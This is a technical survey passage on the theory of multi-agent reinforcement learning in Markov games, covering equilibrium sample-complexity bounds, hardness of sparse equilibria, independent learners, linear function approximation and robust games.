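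For Markov games, exact feedback means exact Q-values, averaged over the other players' policies. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* proves a CCE gap of about $\log T/T$. It builds on fast rates that Cai and colleagues (2024) proved for CEs and Mao and colleagues proved for CCEs. The new CCE rate matches the CE rate in its dependence on $T$.

None of this contradicts the lower bounds, because $T$ counts rounds of computation, not samples. When agents learn from samples, each observed loss contains noise from the random next state and the other agents' random actions. This noise doesn't fade as the policies settle, so predicting the next loss well doesn't help much. An agent could approximate exact feedback by averaging many simulator calls in each round. For an error of 0.01, that takes about 10,000 calls per action per round, or about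 a million per action over 100 rounds. Ordinary follow-the-regularized-leader needs one call per action in each of 10,000 rounds.

The fast rates are useful once the learner has estimated the game and only needs to solve it, as in the second half of the plug-in method.

### Where the bounds don't meet

With a simulator, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms for Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and for CCEs if the number of agents is fixed. Elsewhere there are gaps:

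| Problem | Best upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio | The case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE from play | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2$ | 100 |
| Markov CCE from play | $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S$ | 10,000 |
| CE from play | $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2A$ | 1,000 |
| CCE with a simulator | $H^4S\sum A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | At most $m$ | 10 |

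**The horizon.** V-learning's sample complexity has two extra factors of $H$. Jin and colleagues attribute one to the learning rate. That factor also affects single-agent Q-learning, which needs $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes where value iteration needs $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. ME-Nash-QL's reference values remove it for joint-action tables. A sharper, first-order regret bound, which grows with the total loss of the best action instead of the number of visits, might remove the other factor. It would play the same role as the variance in Q-FTRL.

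Q-FTRL removes both factors, but only by using the simulator. Without a simulator, the agents can't finish step $h+1$ before they start on step $h$ unless they waste data, because every episode passes through all the steps. Methods that learn one step at a time from play, such as SPoCMAR, have more factors of $H$ in their sample bounds than V-learning. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still described V-learning's dependence on the horizon as suboptimal.

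**Correlated equilibria.** A simulator doesn't remove the extra factor of $A$ in any obvious way. If every agent samples all its actions in every round, its swap regret after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{AT}$, so it needs about $A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds of $A$ calls each, which is again $A^2/\varepsilon^2$ calls. The lower bound doesn't show whether the factor is necessary. In the games used to prove it, agent 1's recommendation carries no useful information about the other agents, so CEs are no harder to find than CCEs.

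**Sum or maximum.** In Q-FTRL, only the agent that makes a simulator call learns from it, so the bound contains the sum of the action counts. V-learning's bound contains only the largest action count because all the agents learn from each transition. V-learning can also run on a simulator, since a simulator can generate whole episodes, and it then needs $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. With equal action counts, this is less than Q-FTRL's bound when there are more than $H^2$ agents, or 100 in our case. Chen and colleagues take V-learning's result as evidence that the sum is avoidable, and conjecture that the lower bound of $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ is tight. One way to prove this would be with an algorithm in which all agents learn from the same calls. Each agent would then see the result of only one of its actions per call. Li and colleagues' variance bound doesn't cover that kind of feedback,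 and they list the extension as an open problem.

A result from November 2026 gets the maximum with a Markov output, though at a high price. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that don't fully trust the simulator. Each agent judges a policy by its worst-case return when the true transition probabilities may differ from the simulator's by up to a radius $\rho_i$ in total variation, the share of probability that has moved to other states. Wang's algorithm finds an approximate CCE under this standard in

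$$\frac{H^5D^4SA}{\varepsilon^4} \text{ transitions}, \qquad D = \max_i \min\{H, 1/\rho_i\}.$$

This also gives a bound for ordinary games. Changing the transition probabilities by ρ at every step changes an agent's value by at most $\rho H^2$. With a radius of $\varepsilon/H^2$, a robust CCE with error ε is therefore an ordinary CCE with error at most $2\varepsilon$. At this radius $D$ equals $H$, and the bound becomes $H^9SA/\varepsilon^4$, or $10^{11}$ transitions in our case. This bound is lower than Q-FTRL's only with more than $H^5/\varepsilon^2$ agents, which is 100,000 here.

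## Learners that share no randomness or face other kinds of learner

One might want three guarantees from a multi-agent learning algorithm: an equilibrium at the end of training, low regret during training if everyone runs the same algorithm, and low regret whatever the others do. In a one-shot game, the same bandit algorithm gives all three, so they are easy to confuse. In Markov games, an algorithm can provide one without the others, and V-learning provides only the equilibrium.

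In a Markov game, regret compares an agent's returns with those of the best single policy for whole episodes:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K) = \max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_{i,1}^{\mu,\, \pi_{-i}^k}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi^k}(s_1) \right].$$

As in one-shot games, if every agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon K$, replaying the policies from a randomly drawn episode gives an ε-approximate CCE. This requires μ to range over history-dependent policies too, because a deviator can try to infer during play which episode the others drew. Low regret against any opponents therefore implies low regret in self-play, which implies an approximate CCE, but neither converse holds.

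### Why low regret in each state is not enough

V-learning's bandits have low regret in every state, which sounds as if it should add up to low regret overall. For a Markov deviation μ, the regret does split into contributions from single states:

$$\sum_{k,h,s} d_h^k(s) \sum_{a} \left( \mu_h(a \mid s) - \pi_{i,h}^k(a \mid s) \right) Q_{i,h}^k(s, a).$$

Here $Q_{i,h}^k(s,a)$ is the value of the agent's own action when everyone otherwise follows the policies of episode $k$. The weight $d_h^k(s)$ is the probability that play would have reached $s$ in that episode if the agent had followed μ.

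The bandits only control a sum over actual visits. In the example game, if player 1 nearly always stops, the concert state gets hardly any visits, but if player 1 deviated to entering, play would reach that state in every episode. If player 2 also influenced whether play got there, the weights would change whenever player 2's policy did, and player 1 would need low regret under weights that it can't see and that keep changing.

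### Opponents who can do anything

Bai, Jin and Yu found the first barrier for Markov games in 2020, when they showed that achieving low regret against arbitrary opponents is computationally hard. Their proof, according to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022), adapts an earlier one for single-agent problems, which reduces from learning parity with noise. In that problem, the learner has to find a hidden set of bits from examples that give only the parity of those bits, with some answers flipped, and nobody knows an efficient method. The result left open whether a slow algorithm could achieve low regret in few episodes.

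Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, ruled this out for learners that can't see the opponent's actions. Their game is a combination lock with two states per step, one good and one bad. The right action leads from one good state to the next, a wrong one keeps the learner in bad states for the rest of the episode, and only the last good state gives a reward. The right action in each state never changes, so one fixed policy opens the lock every time. But the opponent flips coins before each episode to decide which state is good at each step, so the learner can't tell from the state it reaches whether its last action was right. With $H$ steps, it has to guess the whole combination, as if it were choosing among $2^H$ slot machines. Its regret over $K$ episodes is at least about $\min\{\sqrt{2^H K}, K\}$. With 30 steps, the learner makes no real progress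 for about a billion episodes.

Seeing the opponent's actions would reveal this particular lock, but Liu, Wang and Jin found games where it doesn't help. Their opponent follows one fixed policy that depends on the episode's history, and at alternate steps the next state is the action it chose. Because the opponent remembers the whole episode, it can make the states behave like observations from an environment with a hidden state, and the learner gains nothing more by seeing its actions. Such an environment can contain a combination lock, so the regret is at least about $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ even in a game of constant size. A bound only $H$ times smaller holds if the opponent draws one of $H$ Markov policies at random before each episode.

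The number of episodes becomes manageable if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode and the learner is compared only with Markov policies. Under these conditions, computation is still hard even if the game is known and the opponent picks at random from a small known set of Markov policies.

### Settling for the minimax value

A weaker benchmark is the agent's minimax value, the most it can guarantee itself when all the others coordinate against it. In the example game, player 1's minimax value is 5/4, which it gets by always stopping. It then has no regret against this benchmark, even if player 2 always plays Bach and entering would have earned 3/4 more per episode.

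Tian and colleagues reach this benchmark with a version of V-learning that gives even more weight to recent visits. Its regret is $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, where $A$ counts only the learner's own actions, so it doesn't depend on the number of opponents. Reaching an average shortfall of ε takes about $H^6SA/\varepsilon^3$ episodes.

Recent visits need extra weight because old data hide a change in the opponent's behaviour. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, illustrate this with a state that the learner visits in each of a million episodes. The state's loss is 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 for the last 10,000. A plain running average never rises above 0.01, so the bandit one step earlier receives losses that add up to about 50 instead of 10,000. Discounting old data faster shortens the lag but leaves fewer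 samples for each estimate. For a V-learning variant that restarts its bandits periodically, they prove that this trade-off causes regret of order $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case, even if the opponent changes its policy only once.

Their own algorithm gets down to $\sqrt{K}$ differently. It keeps a large collection of guesses at the whole value table, each with its own policies, and uses the total loss of each episode to learn which guesses to trust. The collection can contain $(HK+1)^{HS}$ tables, or about $10^{900}$ with ten steps, ten states and $10^8$ episodes. The result therefore shows how many episodes are enough, but the algorithm is impractical to run.

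The same result holds for a stricter benchmark, the empirical Nash value from *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026). It assumes that in each state the opponent uses whichever of the policies it actually played there is worst for the learner. If player 2 always plays Bach, player 1's benchmark rises from 5/4 to 2, which is also the benchmark for ordinary regret.

| What the learner sees of the opponent | Benchmark | Regret after $K$ episodes | Efficient algorithm? |
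|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Best fixed policy | At least $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK}, K\}$ | – |
| Actions | Best Markov policy | At least $\min\{K, 2^H\}/H$ | – |
| Policies, after each episode | Best Markov policy | $\sqrt{H^4S^2A_1A_2K}$ | No |
| Policies, after each episode | Best history-dependent policy | At least $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ | – |
| Nothing | Minimax value | $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Nothing | Empirical Nash value | $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ | None known |

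Liu, Luo and colleagues say it is well established that learners who see the opponent's actions can achieve low regret against the best fixed policy. The second row of the table contradicts this.

### Independent learners and sparse equilibria

The lower bounds above rely on an adversarial opponent, but no agent in self-play is deliberately adversarial. In one-shot games, learners that all run the same algorithm even do better than the worst case. It was therefore reasonable to hope for an efficient algorithm that gives every agent low regret in self-play.

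*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, by Foster, Golowich and Kakade, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees low regret for every agent when all agents run it independently in a general-sum Markov game, assuming that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. Agents that randomize independently play a product policy in every episode, so low regret for all of them over $T$ episodes would give a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) that mixes only $T$ product policies. The paper calls such a CCE sparse and proves that it is hard to compute, even for one program that controls all the agents and knows the game.

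The proof turns a two-player payoff table into a Markov game in which the players play the table's game $H$ times in a row, with payoffs divided by $H$. The state records the last joint action. Suppose we have a sparse CCE of this Markov game that consists of $T$ Markov product policies.

1. One of the $T$ policies is drawn at random, and the players follow it for the whole episode.
2. A deviator doesn't know which policy it is, but sees the opponent's actions. It starts with equal weight on all $T$ candidates and, after each action, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action.
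3. The total loss of the resulting predictions, compared with knowing the draw, is at most $\ln T$, however long the game is. For a million policies that is about 14, so over a few thousand steps the deviator predicts the opponent nearly as well as if it had known the draw all along.
4. It plays a best response to these predictions. If none of the $T$ policies ever prescribed an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table, at least one of the players would gain a lot this way.
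5. But nobody can gain much by deviating from a CCE. So one of the policies must prescribe an approximate Nash equilibrium in some state at some step, and we can find it by checking them all.

A fast method for finding sparse CCEs would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly. The earlier pennies example, in which a deviator with memory did better than one without, is a small instance of this argument.

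If the policies may depend on history, the proof fails because the other player can notice the deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues fix this by adding a third player, the kibitzer, who advises one of the others to switch to a particular action. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would gain by taking the advice, and the advised player loses the same amount. Punishment doesn't work on the kibitzer, because it can always secure at least 0. The question is open for two players with history-dependent policies.

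With many players, there is also a lower bound on the number of samples needed, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about PPAD. In some games with $m$ players, where the numbers of states, steps and actions per player are all polynomial in $m$, finding a sparse CCE takes a number of simulator calls exponential in $m$, unless the mixture has exponentially many parts. This holds even if the simulator returns exact transition probabilities.

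### Why V-learning escapes

V-learning's output isn't sparse. The agents draw a new visit at every step, so a deviator that has identified the policies behind the last action still doesn't know which ones come next. We can write the output as a mixture from which the agents draw a single product policy, but Foster and colleagues count up to $K^{KHS+1}$ policies in that mixture. For $10^7$ episodes, ten states and ten steps, this number has about seven billion digits.

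The theorem does apply to the policies that the agents use during training, since these are Markov product policies and there are only $K$ of them. These policies can't give every agent low regret in general, because V-learning would then be a fast way to find Nash equilibria. This result answers a question that the 2021 papers left open.

The hardness result applies only to agents that share no randomness during play. Agents with a shared seed can train for the first $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ episodes and then use the seed to play V-learning's output for the rest, which gives regret of about $T^{2/3}$.

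The single-controller games described earlier are an exception. Ordinary no-regret learning is efficient in them because only one player's policy determines the visit weights. Farina and colleagues note that each player's payoff is then linear in a suitable description of its own play.

### A slow algorithm that needs no seed

The hardness proof requires episodes that get longer as the payoff table grows, so it does not rule out an independent algorithm that is polynomial for a fixed $H$. Yorulmaz and colleagues published such an algorithm in September 2026. It handles any general-sum game and covers history-dependent deviations.

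Each agent keeps a distribution over its own actions for every state and step, and updates it twice per episode:

1. Before the episode, it shifts the distribution towards the actions with the best values in the last episode, on the guess that the values will be similar this time.
2. All agents play the episode with these distributions.
3. Each agent learns the value of every one of its own actions, in every state, against the others' current policies.
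4. It goes back to the distribution from before the guess and updates it with the values it has just learned.

What is new is the learning rate, which differs between the steps of an episode:

$$\eta_h = \eta_0\, T^{-\alpha_h}, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}.$$

Policies change slowly at early steps and quickly at late steps. For $H = 5$, $T \approx 200{,}000$ and $\eta_0 = 1$, the rate is about 1/20,000 at step 1 and about 1/2 at step 5.

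This deals with the moving weights $d_h^k$, which at step $h$ depend only on what the agents do at earlier steps. Leaving out factors that depend on $H$, on the number of agents and on their actions, the regret that arises at step $h$ is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\eta_h} + \frac{T}{\eta_h}\sum_{l<h}\eta_l + \eta_h\,\eta_H^2\,T.$$

The first term is the usual price of learning in small steps, the second comes from the drift of the weights, and the third from changes in the action values between episodes. If each step learns more slowly than the next by a factor of $T^{3/(3H+1)}$, the largest of these terms are all of order $T^{1-3/(3H+1)}$. After $T$ episodes, the average play is therefore a CCE with an error of about

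$$T^{-3/(3H+1)}.$$

Longer episodes fit more steps into the available range of learning rates, so neighbouring steps have closer learning rates and the error falls more slowly. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires $T$ of about $10^{5.3}$ at $H = 5$ and $10^{10.3}$ at $H = 10$.

The constants matter here because they are raised to the same power as $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem requires $(C/\varepsilon)^{(3H+1)/3}$ episodes, where $C$ is at least $12mH^3\log(A+1)$. For two players with two actions each, five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including $C$ increases the number of episodes from $10^{5.3}$ to more than $10^{24}$.

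Line 3 also requires values that no agent can work out from its own experience of one episode. In a second version, the agents hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes, and each estimates the values using only its own states, actions and rewards. This multiplies the number of episodes by roughly $AH^6/(\kappa\varepsilon^3)$, where κ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching any state when all agents explore a little. In a combination lock κ is exponentially small, so the bound is useless there. In four small test games, where every state came up at least 5% of the time, the equilibrium gap fell steadily with both versions.

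For discounted games, the agents cut the game off once the remaining rewards are too small to matter. With a discount factor of 1/2 and an error of 0.1, they need six steps, and $T$ is about $10^8$, ignoring constants. With a discount factor of 0.9, they need 51 steps, and $T$ is about $10^{67}$. For any fixed discount factor, the number of steps grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $T$ is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$ but much more slowly than an exponential.

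Yorulmaz and colleagues derive their hardness result for discounted games, mentioned earlier with V-learning, from the sparse-CCE theorem. Their construction sends play to an empty state after $H$ steps. The result nearly matches the algorithm, which takes quasi-polynomial time, because it rules out polynomial time if End of the Line takes exponential time. The paper lists the exact complexity as open. The hardness again concerns only sparse equilibria, but if the players share a random seed, backward induction on the shortened game is fast.

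Earlier work by Erez and colleagues measures regret only against Markov policies. Foster and colleagues credit its 2022 version with regret of order $T^{3/4}$ when all agents run the algorithm in a known game. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a 2025 version and report a narrower result, which requires that agents affect one another's losses but not transitions. Under that assumption, opponents do not influence the visit weights. Yorulmaz and colleagues say it is still open whether independent learners can efficiently get low regret against Markov policies without this assumption.

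### What standard independent learners reach

Simple independent rules can converge in two-player zero-sum games. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) presents several based on fictitious play, in which each player responds to a running estimate of the opponent's behaviour. One of them works even if a player never sees the opponent's actions and doesn't know that it has an opponent.

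In general-sum discounted games, we can't expect the same of stationary equilibria, since even a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard to find. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead study what standard methods end up doing when their policies never settle. They describe this behavior with a weaker equilibrium, the Markov Bayes CCE. Suppose a set of stationary policies, one for each agent, is drawn from those that came up during learning, and each agent sees the current state but not the draw. In a Markov Bayes CCE, no agent gains by replacing its current action with a fixed one when everyone, including the deviator, follows the drawn policies from the next step on.

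Learners reach the set of Markov Bayes CCEs if they have low regret in each state and accurately estimate the value of the current joint policy. D'Andrea and Light prove that two familiar methods do both. One is an actor-critic method, which learns values and policies together in one continuous run of play. The other is a policy-gradient method that plays separate episodes and needs only the states and each agent's own actions and rewards. Its equilibrium gap shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes. Conversely, some learners with these two properties reach each Markov Bayes CCE, so no smaller set would contain every outcome.

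This doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the permitted deviations are weak. In the pennies example, repeated with discounting, player 1 choosing at random and player 2 always playing one randomly drawn side form a Markov Bayes CCE, since any single action by player 1 matches half the time. A player 1 who remembers earlier rounds could still exploit player 2.

D'Andrea and Light recover an approximate stationary CCE in games where each of many agents has only a small influence on the next state, such as traffic routing. The error is inversely proportional to the number of agents. For continuing play in general games, they know of no result on whether independent learners can have low regret against fixed Markov policies.

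## State spaces too large for a table

Every bound for V-learning and its relatives contains $S$, the number of states. Go has about $3^{361}$ board positions, or $10^{172}$, and a robot's position and speed vary continuously. In such settings the agents almost never see the same state twice. V-learning keeps one bandit per state and step, so each bandit would get about one observation and its policy would stay close to random. The value estimates and the output policy have the same problem, because both rely on earlier visits to the same state.

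The usual remedy is function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters, so data from one state also improve the estimates for others. In the linear version, a single agent estimates $Q(s, a)$ as $\phi(s, a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s, a)$ is a vector of $d$ known features of the state and action, and $\theta$ is a vector of $d$ weights that it learns.

V-learning can't simply replace its table with such a formula. Its bandits would have to share data between states and still have low regret in each one, even though the losses keep changing and each agent sees only the result of the action it took. In 2024, *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, by Dai, Cui and Du, described a high-probability guarantee of this kind as an open problem for linear features.

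### Features for joint actions, and for an agent's own

The first linear methods for Markov games used features $\phi(s, \boldsymbol{a})$ of the joint action. A game without special structure then needs one feature for each state and joint action, so $d = S\prod A_i$, and a bound polynomial in $d$ is again exponential in the number of agents. For ten states and ten agents with ten actions each, $d$ is $10^{11}$.

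Two papers from February 2023 independently proposed the alternative, independent linear function approximation. They are *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, by Cui, Zhang and Du, and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, by Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin. Each agent has features $\phi_i(s, a_i)$ of the state and its own action only. The assumption is that for fixed policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others and any values $V$ for the next step, some weights $\theta$ satisfy

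$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[ r_i(s, \boldsymbol{a}) + V(s') \right] = \phi_i(s, a_i)^\top \theta \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a_i.$$

The weights may change whenever the other players change their policies, but the features stay the same. A game without special structure now needs only $d = SA_i$ features.

In congestion games, $d$ can be much smaller than the number of actions. Suppose commuters choose routes through a network of 20 roads, and each road on an agent's route gives a reward that depends on how many agents use it. An agent may have up to $2^{20}$ routes, about a million, but 20 features are enough, each indicating whether a particular road is on the route. The weight of a road is the agent's expected reward from it, given how the others choose their routes.

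If the assumption covered all policies of the other agents, hardly any games would satisfy it. Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin prove this by comparing two policies for the others that differ only in one state X. Agent $i$'s expected outcomes in every other state are the same under both policies, so the difference between the two weight vectors has zero inner product with those states' feature vectors. If the others' actions in X affect the next state, the two policies can be chosen so that this inner product is nonzero for at least one of X's feature vectors. That vector is then not a linear combination of the other states' vectors, which is possible for at most $d$ states when there are $d$ features. With $m$ agents, the joint action can therefore affect the transitions in at most $md$ states per step. They call such a game "essentially tabular".

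Both papers therefore require linearity only for some policies. Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin require it for linear argmax policies, which choose the action with the highest $\phi_i(s, a_i)^\top w$ for some weights $w$. Cui and colleagues require it for the policies their algorithm needs to evaluate. Their assumption is harder to check in advance, but it only has to hold approximately, and a misfit of ν raises the final error from ε to $\varepsilon + 4\nu$.

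### Replaying old policies to collect new data

An agent can't reuse old data directly because the other agents have since changed their policies. Both algorithms instead store the agents' past policies and replay them to collect new data. The old policies bring the agents to a wide range of states, where the agents then play their current policies.

PReFI, the algorithm of Cui and colleagues, keeps a collection of past joint policies and works as follows:

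1. The agents start at step $H$ and work back to step 1. At each step $h$, every agent runs a no-regret learner in every state.
2. In each round, the agents collect a new batch of episodes for each agent $i$ in turn. They draw a policy from the collection and follow it up to step $h$. There agent $i$ still follows the old policy, while the others use their learners' current policies.
3. Agent $i$ fits the weights to its batch by least squares, with the reward plus the next state's value as the target. It adds a bonus that is large for features that are rare in the batch. This gives an estimate for each of its own actions in every state, which it passes to its learners.
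4. After the last round, the joint policy for step $h$ is to pick a round at random with a shared seed and play everyone's policies from that round.
5. When the policy for all steps is complete, the agents play it until it has produced enough new information for at least one agent. They add it to the collection and return to line 1.

The output is the policy with the smallest certified gap, as in Multi-Nash-VI. Each state has its own learner, but the agents don't have to store all $10^{172}$ of them. An agent keeps the fitted weights from each round, and when it reaches a new state, it uses them to compute the inputs the learner there would have received and the policy that learner would now play.

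In line 3, an agent estimates the value of all its actions, whereas a V-learning bandit gets feedback only on the action it plays. This is possible because all agents run the same program, so the others can keep their policies fixed while agent $i$ collects a batch. PReFI then needs only a standard no-regret learner with full feedback, which avoids the open bandit problem. But it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in each batch, so its bound contains $1/\varepsilon^4$.

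Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin follow the same plan but reduce the batch to one episode per agent in each round. To cover all its actions with so little data, each agent chooses its action at step $h$ uniformly at random when its turn comes. Its learner adds random noise to the estimated values and picks the action with the highest result, so it uses only linear argmax policies. After finishing the policy for a step, the agents collect more data to estimate its value.

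The basic version of this algorithm, VLPR, re-solves the whole game after every episode. Over $T$ episodes it does $T$ solves, each replaying up to $T$ rounds, so the bound again contains $1/\varepsilon^4$. The accelerated version, AVLPR, re-solves only when the data have changed enough. In a tabular game, this happens when some state's visit count at some step has doubled. A count can double only about 20 times in a million episodes, so with ten states and ten steps AVLPR does at most about 2,000 solves instead of a million. Doing fewer solves reduces the $1/\varepsilon^4$ in the bound to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

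When agents use features, each has its own measure of how much the data have changed, so they must tell each other when to solve again. PReFI needs about $mHd$ rounds of these messages, which are a few bits long. Both algorithms also need a shared seed during training, as SPoCMAR does.

### The bounds

All the methods in this table output Markov policies. The last column is for ten agents with ten actions each, ten features, ten steps and a permitted error of 1.

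| Method | Equilibrium | Episodes | The case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReFI | CCE | $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{18}$ |
| PReFI with swap regret | CE | $m^4H^{10}d^4A/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{19}$ |
| AVLPR | CCE | $m^2H^6d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{17}$ |
| Dai, Cui and Du | CCE | $m^4H^6d^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{15}$ |

The factor $A^5$ in AVLPR's bound comes from the uniformly random actions. Increasing the number of actions per agent from ten to 100 raises this bound to $10^{22}$ episodes, but changes PReFI's CCE bound only logarithmically. The two papers assume linearity for different policies, so neither result is simply better.

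Dai and colleagues remove the $A^5$ factor and keep the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. AVLPR's analysis requires a bound, known in advance, on how much any agent could gain by deviating in each state, and nobody could prove one for a learner that explores more efficiently. Dai and colleagues instead allow an estimate that depends on the data and is small only on average. The agents run the learner several times and keep, in each state, the run with the smallest total estimate. By Markov's inequality, each run has at least a 50% chance of coming within twice the average, so the probability that 20 runs all fail is at most one in a million. All agents must keep the same run in a given state, because each agent's estimates depend on how the others played in that run.

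This bound leaves out a factor of $\log S$, which is small enough not to matter for Go but infinite for a continuous state space. Dai and colleagues list removing it as future work. They also report that Fan and colleagues (2024) need only $m^2d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or $10^{10}$ in this case, with a simulator that can return to any state already visited.

These methods are a poor choice for games small enough for tabular methods. With ten states and ten actions, $d$ is 100 and the best bound in the table is $10^{20}$ episodes. The bound for Multi-Nash-VI, which keeps a table over joint actions, is $10^{16}$ for ten agents and becomes the larger of the two only with more agents.

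Replay is more useful in the tabular case, where there are no features. Actions in one state give no information about actions in another, so the kind of bandit algorithm V-learning uses works again, and one episode per round is enough. Each solve takes about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is V-learning's entire bound, and there are about $HS$ solves. This gives the earlier bound of $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a Markov CCE. The agents don't need to exchange messages because they all see the same states and therefore the same counts.

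### Nash equilibria and weaker guarantees

Markov potential games remain an exception to the hardness of finding Nash equilibria. In Nash-CA, one agent at a time learns while the others keep their policies fixed. Cui and colleagues adapt it by using a single-agent learner for linear features. The adapted algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in $m^2H^7d^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, or $m^2F^2/\varepsilon^3$ for a congestion game with $F$ roads. For ten commuters and 20 roads, that is $40{,}000/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

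For formulas that are not linear, Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin propose another algorithm, DOPMD, which has a weaker guarantee. Each agent has a fixed list of policies and keeps a probability for each one. The algorithm finds a CCE against deviations to policies on the list. The number of episodes it needs grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$ and only with the logarithm of the list's length. This covers games with continuous states and actions, such as linear control problems with several controllers. But the agents must update every probability on lists that may be enormous, and the guarantee implies little about other deviations. The paper gives a game where no agent can gain by deviating to a Markov policy, but deviating to a policy with memory gains at least $H/4$.

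### Games that may differ from the training environment

Wang (November 2026) studies robust Markov games, in which agents judge a policy by its worst-case return over transition probabilities close to the simulator's, because a simulator is never exactly right. Wang shows why the usual methods fail in these games.

Suppose an agent can reach two next states, worth 0 and 1, and the worst case can move a total probability of up to 1/2 from one to the other. The other agents toss a fair coin between two actions, one that always leads to the first state and one that always leads to the second. If the worst case applies to each joint action separately, the values are 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. If we average the transition probabilities first, each state has probability 1/2, the worst case moves all the probability of the second state to the first, and the value is 0.

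V-learning and its relatives use the value of one sampled next state as the target, which is correct on average in an ordinary game. For robust values, no function of one sampled state is correct on average, because its average is linear in the transition probabilities and the worst-case value isn't.

Wang therefore samples a batch of next states for the joint action that the agents have just drawn, and computes the worst case from the frequencies in the batch. All agents use the same batch, so the bound does not contain the product of the action counts. However, the bound given earlier, $H^5D^4SA/\varepsilon^4$ transitions with $D$ at most $H$, has higher powers of $H$, $D$ and $1/\varepsilon$ than the $H^3DS\prod A_i/\varepsilon^2$ of the corresponding method with joint actions. With ten steps, ten actions per agent and $D = 10$, the new bound is smaller from seven agents upwards for an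 error of 1, and from nine for an error of 0.1. The algorithm also needs a simulator and known rewards.

Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, combine robustness with independent linear features. They average over the other agents' actions before taking the worst case, which gives the value of 0 in the example. At the same radius, this is at least as pessimistic as treating each joint action separately. Their simulator method samples at most $d(d+1)/2$ state-action pairs per agent, chosen so that their features represent those of all other pairs. It needs $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ transitions, or $10^{12}$ in the case with ten features.

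For learning from play, Gai and Shi prove a regret of $dAH^2\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The agents must be able to train in the worst-case environment for their current value estimates, as when engineers set up difficult driving scenarios. If they can train only in the ordinary environment, low regret is impossible in general, even for a single agent. The regret counts only one policy per round, although the agents play many more episodes each round to collect data.

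A further limitation is that Gai and Shi assume linearity for all joint policies. By the argument of Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin, the agents' joint action can then affect the training environment's transitions in at most $md$ states per step, even if the state space is infinite.

### Neural networks in place of the table

In practice, a neural network usually replaces the table. It takes the state as input and outputs the Q-values, and training moves the output for the action just taken towards the same target as in the tabular rule. For Nash Q-learning, the network needs one output for each combination of agent and joint action, which is 200 for two agents with ten actions each and $10^{11}$ for ten such agents. Training also requires solving the stage game at the next state.

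Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, report that calling the Lemke–Howson solver at every update is slow, and that the program can crash on a degenerate stage game, where ties between best responses leave the algorithm's path undefined. Fictitious play is an alternative, but it often fails to converge.

Medhin and colleagues' own method avoids the solver. Each player keeps Q-values only for its own actions, and its target uses the highest of them in the next state, so both players run ordinary Q-learning separately. They prove that in two-player games with finitely many states, the method converges to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the players' learning rates for every action add up to infinity, which requires them to keep trying every action. Always playing the action with the highest value doesn't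 ensure this. In Bowling's prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who start with Q-values of zero and happen to cooperate first will cooperate forever, because defecting still has a value of 0 in their tables. Each would gain by defecting, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

Medhin and colleagues tested a version with deep networks on Hu and Wellman's grid games and on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with hidden cards. Their results were comparable to those in earlier work. But the convergence theorem for tables doesn't carry over to networks, where an update for one state also changes the values of others. Even for a single agent, Q-learning with function approximation can diverge.
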